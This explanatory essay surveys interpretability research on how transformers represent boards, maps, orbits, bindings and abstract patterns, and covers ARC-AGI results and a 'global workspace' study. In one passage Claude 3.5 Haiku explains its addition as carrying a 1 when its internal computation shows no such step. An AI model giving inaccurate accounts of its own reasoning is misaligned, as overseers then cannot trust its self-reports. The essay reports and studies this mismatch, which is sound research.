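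Li and colleagues changed one square at a time in 1,000 positions. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, and counted both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edited network made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 positions, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. No legal game could reach these positions, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for them. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, simply by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

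The network's internal board can be decoded and affects its predictions, but the network doesn't rely on it alone. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be relying on a simpler cue. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at this stage, which suggests that it combines both methods.

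### Computing the board with many small rules

Othello-GPT has to work out each board largely from the list of moves, whereas a person following a game would update the board after each move. Updating it that way would require the finished board from the previous move, to determine which discs the new move flips. That board exists only in late layers, and the early layers at the next position can't access it. The network also has only eight layers, too few to work through a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time.

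*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concludes that the network works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, when a player has placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does so even when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers have to correct the result.

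The network seems to predict legal moves in the same piecemeal way. The report counts 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly, and each neuron raises the probability of a move to one particular square. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game. But ablating a single pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average.

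The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm for the board. They also worried that findings from the network might not apply to language models, because its 25 million parameters gave it room to memorise far more rules than the game requires.

Their analysis changes the explanation of how the network computes the board, but there is still good evidence that it represents the board internally and uses that representation. Editing a square in the internal board changes the predicted moves, whether one algorithm or a thousand rules computed it. Partial rules can add up to a nearly complete method, as they do for small sums. But Othello-GPT seems to have learned separate versions of the rule for trapping discs for different squares, whereas a person who knows the rule can apply it anywhere on the board. A correct internal board therefore doesn't show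 that the network has learned the general rules of Othello.

### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in what they allow hundreds of moves later. A better test is whether the model allows the same continuations after different sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

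The researchers applied this test to taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on the routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. The training sets ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million routes.

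The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their next turns were valid, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of start and destination pairs that had not appeared in training.

Vafa and colleagues then gave each model two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. They sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. A single mismatch counted as a failure. In a separate test, they introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random valid ones and letting it continue. They also ran both tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT.

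| Training data | Same-position score (1 is perfect) | Valid without detours | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% | Valid with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
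| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The shortest-route model completed 69% of its routes, but a single detour was probably enough to make it fail in most cases. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of routes that long will have no detour, which is close to the share the model completed.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise be followed. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain the false streets, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

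But the random-walk model, whose map contained these impossible streets, still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were detours, so an incoherent map can support fairly robust navigation. The same-position test is very strict because a model fails if it has one mismatch in 30. The test may also be unfair to models trained on shortest routes or championship games, because they learned to predict what a good driver or player would do, not everything the rules allow. The detour test avoids this problem by accepting any valid route to the destination, and the shortest-route models still failed it badly.

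In Othello, the model trained on random games passed both tests, while the one trained on championship games failed both. Li and colleagues' best probe had decoded the board from the championship model with an error of only 9.4%, and most of that model's moves were legal, so a decodable board was not enough to make it robust. There were about 180 times as many random games, and they included positions that experts would avoid, so it is unclear whether quantity or variety made the difference.

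Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in pretrained language models, using puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues determined all the seats. But it scored only 0.21 on a version of the same-position test, in which two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible. It often accepted a further clue after one set but rejected the same clue after the other. Newer models may do better.

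### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will go, but Newton's law also applies to other problems.

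Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model's predictions for new solar systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

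The researchers reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn a related quantity. They fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from only the two most similar known cases, recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

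Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The formulas are good evidence that it did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied five other laws, because a program that fits a formula to bad predictions will produce a strange one, and may produce a different one each time.

The same study suggests that a model might instead learn which moves are legal. The researchers took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves from 1 million games and fine-tuned it to output the board. It often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. Training on next moves does little to make a network distinguish positions that allow the same moves. Still, this training helped with some new tasks. A transformer that had it identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4%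 for one without it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's failure to its design. One problem was that the model started training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A model that represents positions this badly will struggle to calculate the distance used in Newton's law.

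The other problem was that the model's context included too much of the past. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. When the context held 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it held just two, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with about 0.9.

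For small time steps, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the effect of gravity. With only two positions, the model must compute the acceleration due to gravity from the planet's position. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which Liu and colleagues found gave more accurate predictions over long periods. Training a model only to predict orbits may therefore favor learning Kepler's method and nothing further.

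This reply supports the view that transformers can represent forces, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues used a simpler setting, with one planet and a sun that never changed. They decoded the force with probes, but did not edit it or test whether the model could apply it to a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still not used it here.

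### Who filled which cup

A language model that reads a story has to work out which property belongs to which character. After "Ana lives in Peru. Ben lives in Japan", it has to link each person to the right country, as well as represent the people and countries themselves. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the model attaches an abstract label, a binding ID, to each item. Ana and Peru share one label, and Ben and Japan another. To answer a question about where Ana lives, the model finds the country with Ana's label.

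They tested this by swapping the model's activity for the two countries. If the model had looked up countries by their place in the text, the swap should have swapped its answers too. The model still matched Ana with Peru and Ben with Japan, because each label had moved with its country.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a more detailed version of this mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In their account, the model finds the answer like this:

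1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first" in their category, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it brings together three labels: second character, second container and second drink. At "beer", it does the same with the labels for "first".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. An attention head matches these with the labels at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
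4. Later heads use the label "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copy it to the last token as the answer.

This resembles the copying circuit, in which a head also matches a mark left earlier in the text. But here the model matches labels that it has created, and it reaches the word in two lookups.

To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with new drinks, in which the answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the model's activity at the last token of this story into its run on the original story. If the model had already retrieved the word, it should answer "tea". If it had only retrieved the label "first drink", it should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either story.

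When the researchers patched layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", but when they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The "beer" answers show that the model uses the label, as it is hard to see how a model that worked only from associations between words could produce them.

Some stories also state that one character can see the other. If Carla can see Bob, she should know about the beer too. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model then creates another label that links Carla to Bob, and uses it to answer questions about Carla by retrieving what Bob did. This gives the model a way to keep a character's beliefs separate from the facts of the story.

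Labels based on order may work less well in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Information about position was reliable for items near the beginning or end of the text but imprecise for those in the middle, where two other mechanisms provided more precise signals. Order labels may work best in stories with two characters, which have hardly any middle.

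The belief-tracking experiments include no test comparable to the taxi detours. Each used 80 stories with the same structure, and the model had already answered the questions about all of them correctly. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in a second set of stories, and they studied two other models. But their main stories include explicit statements about who can see whom, so the model never has to infer this from a closed door or a character's turned back.

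## Unfamiliar problems: building a procedure or retrieving one

The stories in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct kept track of who had filled which cup all had the same structure. A model could have a good procedure for such stories and still fail on a problem that needs a procedure it has never learned. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made this his main criticism of language models in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

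Chollet credits models with more than looking up text. In the passage that Inference Magazine quotes, he says that they memorise a large stock of small programs. Given a new puzzle, a model finds a program that fits and applies it, which he calls "program fetching". In his view, more training adds more programs, which makes the model more skilled and useful but no more intelligent, because it still doesn't write new programs for new problems.

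Most circuits that researchers have found are compatible with this position. Even a model that adds new numbers with a perfectly general algorithm is still retrieving a stored program. A better test is a task that the prompt defines only through examples, so that the model has to work out the task as well as perform it.

### A vector that calls up a task

Given a list of words paired with their opposites, followed by "push", a model has to infer that it should give an opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information:

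1. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts with correct examples of one task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

GPT-J has 448 heads, and the researchers kept the ten with the largest effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of what these heads write on average:

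vₜ = Σₕ (average output of head h on task t)

They then added this vector to the residual stream, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model read a single word with no examples. Across six tasks, such as giving plurals and capital cities, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These tests left out words that the model got wrong even with ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital-city vector it continued with Amsterdam.

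Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point still have to perform the task. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure but doesn't carry it out. This is close to what Chollet describes, with the vector serving as the name of a stored program.

The researchers could also combine some of these vectors by simple arithmetic. One task was to read a list of countries and give the capital of the last one. They built a vector for it from three others:

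last capital = last word + first capital − first word

| Task, for the last word in a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from examples | Vector built by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, GPT-J did nearly twice as well with the built vector as with ten examples. It can therefore carry out a combination of two operations that it often fails to infer for itself. But the researchers did the combining, and their method failed for most of the tasks in the table. The result shows that some stored procedures can be combined, which would be necessary for a system that builds new ones, but not that the model combines them unaided.

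### A B A with new words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler kind of inference in more detail. In the prompt "lamp fox lamp, river coat river, spoon cloud", the pattern is A B A, so the next word should be "spoon". If the first two groups were "lamp fox fox" and "river coat coat", the pattern would be A B B and the answer would be "cloud". The experimenters used random tokens so that associations between particular words could not help. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% right after two examples.

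They propose that the model works in three stages:

1. **From words to roles.** In early layers, "symbol abstraction" heads at the second "lamp" attend to the first one. They pass on mainly its place in the group, and not the word, so the position now holds "same as the first item", or role A. The second "river" gets the same role.
2. **From roles to the next role.** In middle layers, "symbolic induction" heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each complete group. Both have role A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
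3. **From the role back to a word.** In later layers, "retrieval" heads use A as a pointer. They attend to the first word of the incomplete group and copy "spoon".

The main test used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different patterns. A pair shortened to one example per prompt could be "lamp fox lamp, spoon cloud" and "fox lamp lamp, cloud spoon". The answer to both is "spoon", which has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If researchers copy role B from the second run into the first, which is called patching, the model should look for the second word of "spoon cloud" and answer "cloud", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching had this kind of effect where the account predicts, first at the last word of each example and then, in middle layers, at the end of the prompt.

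Switching off the highest-scoring heads quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while the researchers had to switch off almost all of the other heads to get the same result. They also found that symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.86) and mostly not the induction heads of the copying circuit (a correlation of 0.11). In this task, the function vector therefore seems to hold the predicted role.

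The heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so roles are not perfectly separate from words. But a classifier that learned to tell A B A from A B B on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on completely different ones. Part of the activity therefore represents the pattern regardless of the words.

### A template with blanks

Yang and colleagues call their findings "strikingly at odds" with the view of models as stochastic parrots. The findings do contradict that view if a stochastic parrot is a model that uses only statistics about particular words. They are much easier to reconcile with Chollet's position. The three types of head are in place before the model reads the prompt, which supplies only the words and a choice between two patterns. Chollet could therefore call them a single stored program that takes the words and the choice of pattern as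 inputs.

Yang and colleagues also found the three stages of the A B A mechanism when models completed letter strings by moving forwards or backwards through the alphabet, and when they completed verbal analogies with synonyms or opposites. They found all three types of head in each model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but the evidence was weak in GPT-2, which did poorly on the task. The heads that mattered for A B A also tended to matter for letter strings, but the correlations were lower or negative for verbal analogies. Training therefore seems more likely to have produced several mechanisms with a similar structure than a single one that handles any pattern.

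In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what leads a network to learn roles. They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the patterns A B A and A B B. To test whether a network used roles, they swapped the two patterns' average activity at the third word and counted how often the answer changed to match the swapped-in pattern.

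With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, the answer changed in nearly every case. With 100 tokens, it changed in only 5% of cases, although the networks were already at least 95% accurate on test prompts. Training on ten patterns instead of two, with the same 100 tokens, raised the share of changed answers to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies also learned to use roles if training continued long after they had mastered the task, much as in grokking.

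In another experiment by Li and Webb, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B, and the test reversed these roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when every token had a fixed role in training, because they had learned which tokens go where. Networks with larger vocabularies passed. Variety in the training data therefore seems to determine whether a network learns the pattern or a shortcut. Network design mattered much less, since even an MLP, which has no attention, learned to use roles.

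The small networks reproduced only the first of the three stages, and applied the pattern to new words differently from the large models. All these tests also used patterns from training. A network that handles A B A with any tokens has generalised to new words, but to show that it can build a procedure, it would have to work out a kind of pattern it had never trained on.

Researchers look for similar shortcuts in large models by rewording benchmark problems. GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and models of the time often did worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether a model lacks a general method or has one but misreads the question, as may happen with sums written in words.

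### Steps in one pass, and steps on paper

In the A B A mechanism, each step needs the result of the previous one, so the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take before it writes a token. If a procedure needs two layers for each step, a model with 80 layers, such as Llama-3.1 70B, can take at most 40 steps. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because information that moves from one position to another also moves up through the layers.

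Working in parallel can save steps. To add 64 numbers, a model could add them in pairs, then add the 32 results in pairs, and so on, which takes 6 rounds instead of 63. But working in parallel doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the last one, as in exploring an unfamiliar game.

A model that writes out its reasoning runs a new pass through its layers for every token. Over 100 written tokens, the 80-layer model can run up to 8,000 layers in sequence. It can also use its circuits in any order, for example by writing "Texas" before it looks up the capital.

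Writing a token loses information, because a choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits. Later passes can also read the internal activity at earlier positions, which holds far more. But a result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token.

Written reasoning blurs the difference between retrieving a procedure and building one. A programmer writes a new program by combining existing instructions in a new way. A model that retrieves one small program in each pass could likewise assemble a new procedure over hundreds of passes. Chollet's view that models retrieve procedures rather than build them could therefore be right about a single pass but wrong about the whole text.

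Some observers see the whole model as an enormous lookup table that stores shallow circuits instead of answers. In their view, a fast, highly parallel process picks the circuits that suit the current text, and written reasoning strings them together. They point out that a model working on a hard problem often tries one ready-made strategy after another, and less often uses the details of a failed attempt to devise a better one.

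Others reply that shallow circuits can combine into a powerful system. Logic gates are much simpler than these circuits, yet a machine with enough of them can run any program. A shallow circuit can also work across a whole class of problems, as in the one-layer network that learned modular addition. People, too, rely heavily on habit and can hold only a few things in mind at once.

The reply about logic gates is correct about what circuits can do in principle, but it leaves open whether training has taught models to choose and order their circuits well when no familiar sequence works. The observation about failed attempts is easier to check, because players can pass some tests only by learning from their failed attempts.

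### The ARC puzzles

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to find out whether a system can solve problems it hasn't prepared for. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. At the time of the 2024 interview, the highest score was 35%, according to Inference Magazine. OpenAI's o3 later reached 87.5%, using a lot of computation and extra training on a set of the puzzles. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, reports that the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored over 90% on both the first and second versions.

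The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. At the release, Chollet said that even the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model, in a run that cost $26,000.

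When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Semafor also reported. After Astra's result, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had expected, and brought forward his forecast for AGI. The new forecast is compatible with his older claim about fetching. He could keep that claim by saying that models now fetch much better programs, or drop it by saying that they have begun to build programs.

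### Why the score doesn't identify the mechanism

Astra's result is good evidence that a model can learn from its own attempts at a game. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 "未知に挑む力"人間超える* reports that in a second setup tested by ARC Prize, Astra finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. Trying moves at random would take far more actions. But a model could get this score by retrieving a good general routine for exploring games, by recalling similar games from its training, or by building a new procedure for each game. Even on a tiny task, accuracy reveals little about how a network solves it, since Li and Webb's networks could score above 95% with or without roles.

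The score also depends on the harness, the program that gives the model the state of the game and controls what it can carry forward. The standard harness lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. The second setup, which retains the model's reasoning state, raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The standard run already used the maximum effort setting, according to EconoTimes (2026), so more effort doesn't explain the gap. The same weights did better with a better memory, as one would expect if much of the work takes place over many passes.

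Astra's notes offer some evidence about that work. In one game, it recorded the direction of a hub, the lengths of the moving parts, and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, regards such notes as symbolic models of the game, which he has long argued AI needs. He adds that outsiders don't know how robust this ability is, and that little is known about how the system works.

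If a game was absent from Astra's training, Astra can't have retrieved whole the description of the controls it wrote while playing. But a model's written account may not match its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when its attribution graph showed no such step. Researchers could test Astra's notes by swapping two controls in them and changing nothing else. If Astra then pressed the wrong button, it would be using the notes as a procedure, whereas if it still played correctly, the procedure it was using would be somewhere else.

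Tracing the circuits behind those moves would require Astra's weights, which OpenAI has not released. The closest evidence from inside a model is still the work on patterns such as A B A, where the whole task fits into one pass. Researchers could extend that work with an open model that solves some of the grid puzzles. They could choose puzzles that combine two familiar operations in an unfamiliar way and check whether the model represents each operation separately before it answers. If swapping one operation for another changed the answer as predicted, the model would have assembled its procedure from parts.

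## Likeness to and difference from human reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the right answer to 36 + 59, but by a method that doesn't look human. When a user asks how it got 95, its output describes the familiar method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The attribution graph for the sum contains no carrying, only one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit.

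In a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and its physical parts. Two systems can match in some of these and differ in others. Someone who adds 36 and 59 with a pencil and someone who uses an abacus solve the same problem and both carry a 1, but they use different tools. Claude solves the same problem with a different procedure and different physical parts, and a test score can show only that it solves the problem. Brains and transformers have different physical parts, so the open question is how similar their procedures are.

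### When the explanation and the method differ

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how Claude adds and how it explains addition to separate learning processes. The model learned to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add because adding helped it predict answers, and this did not require the method in those explanations. The training objective favours a textbook description of carrying regardless of how the model added 36 and 59.

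Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this mismatch with evidence about people. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, both neuroscientists, to comment on a newer study of its models. They cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which an experimenter secretly switches the options and people then explain a choice they did not make. They also write that people have real insight into their own thinking, but mostly when that thinking is slow and step by step.

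Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and reports carrying a 1 is probably right, but someone who answers 95 at once may have much less idea how they did it. The second case is the fairer comparison with Claude, which also answered without writing any steps. But choice blindness concerns people's reasons for a preference, so it doesn't show that they misdescribe their arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache themselves say the parallel is not yet well documented.

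### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models, unlike people, use very different kinds of mechanism in parallel. But variety alone can't be the difference, because the psychologist Robert Siegler's research showed that children and adults also mix remembered answers, rules of thumb and written methods in arithmetic. You may know 6 + 9 by heart, turn 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1, and work out 4,747 + 3,838 on paper.

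Claude can use several methods at once on a single problem, which differs from using different methods for different problems. When it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a two-step path and a shortcut both raise the score of "Austin" in the same pass through the model.

Brains work in parallel too. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that run side by side, mostly without our awareness. These processors can produce conflicting results. For example, Dehaene and Naccache mention that visual illusions can change what people see and report without changing how they move their hands.

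Beckmann and Queloz's contrast is therefore too strong if it covers all human thinking, but it is more plausible for deliberate arithmetic. A person adding in columns follows one method and might then check the result with a rough estimate. Claude needs both its rough path and its exact path to determine the answer, so the rough path is not a check on the exact one.

### Traces of next-word training

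People who can add in digits can usually add in words, in any language they know well. De Varda and colleagues found that the models they tested often failed at this, and they mention similar gaps in other tasks. Models write better code in Python than in less common programming languages such as OCaml, and answer the same questions better in English than in languages with little training text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) call such patterns "embers of autoregression", after the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it. They argue that learning to predict text shapes how a model behaves on other tasks. A model should then do better when the problem and its answer resemble common text, even if the same rule solves every case. For example, decoding a message by moving each letter back three places in the alphabet takes the same steps whether the result is a proverb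 or a list of unrelated words.

The results with number words fit this account, but they don't isolate the effect of next-word training. People also do better with formats they have practised, and de Varda and colleagues didn't give the 2,000 problems to people. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters and had to answer immediately. A current commercial model could first rewrite the problem in digits, so it may show a gap of a different size.

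### A small set of concepts the model can report

According to global workspace theory, people can report some of their thoughts because a small part of what the brain processes enters a shared "workspace", where many processors can use it for speech, planning and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

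They began with concepts that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream h at position t affects the final layer at that position and later ones:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

J_ℓ is an average over 1,000 texts. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. If a small push along one direction raises the later score of "orange" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another, the average effect across the two is 0.2. A direction that promotes "orange" in only one of the 1,000 texts would have an average effect near zero.

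Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. The "J-space" is the set of states formed by combining a few of these directions, typically up to 25. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the lens readout partway through the word "crookedly". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the token the model had to write next.

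The important tests changed the contents of the J-space. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To see whether the J-space matters more than other activity, the researchers built each concept's representation without the lens and split it in two. They then swapped each part separately:

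| What they swapped | Naming an item, such as a sport: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variation in the concepts used for naming, and 10 to 15% in those used for the two-step questions. When the researchers held that part at its original value, the 28% in the last row fell to 6%. This suggests that the rest of the concept worked mostly by changing the J-space later on.

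Other tasks hardly used the J-space. While the model processed a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then reported that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. The most severe form of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

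This resembles the human division between deliberate and automatic thinking, but some of the parallels are weaker than others. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept became more active than when they didn't mention it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. But mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so some of the model's apparent control may just be a response to the word.

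The same lens direction also didn't work equally well across operations. Swapping France for China should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps of number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens misses. If Claude 3.5 Haiku also couldn't report its addition paths, that would help explain why it falsely described carrying, but this is a guess about an older model.

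### What outside reviewers made of the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the whole architecture the theory describes. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions and keep a thought active, whereas in a transformer they pass through the layers in one direction. The lens can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

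Dehaene and Naccache are enthusiastic about the parallels but raise several differences. All the earlier text remains equally available to the model's attention, unlike a person's past. They also question the capacity of the J-space, since about 25 lens directions were active at once and most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model lists of unrelated words. At any point, the J-space held only about six of the words the model had read, counting every layer, and one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. The model seems to have represented the category, with each member's direction as part of it.

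Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. In response, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it jumped to one country or the other. The theory predicts this kind of threshold, but the experiment doesn't show that many different contents compete for entry as they do in people.

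In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues, mostly from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies AI consciousness, separate three claims: that a model has some representations it can report and reason with, that these form one connected stream with shared mechanisms, and that they form a workspace that coordinates specialised modules, as the theory describes. They find strong evidence for the first claim but not enough for the second. They point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it may be unsurprising that many parts of the model respond to them.

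Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, offers a simpler explanation in the same collection. A model that takes several steps in one pass has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and it is efficient for many circuits to share one direction for each concept. He finds the evidence for such a working memory convincing but declines to judge whether it resembles a human workspace.

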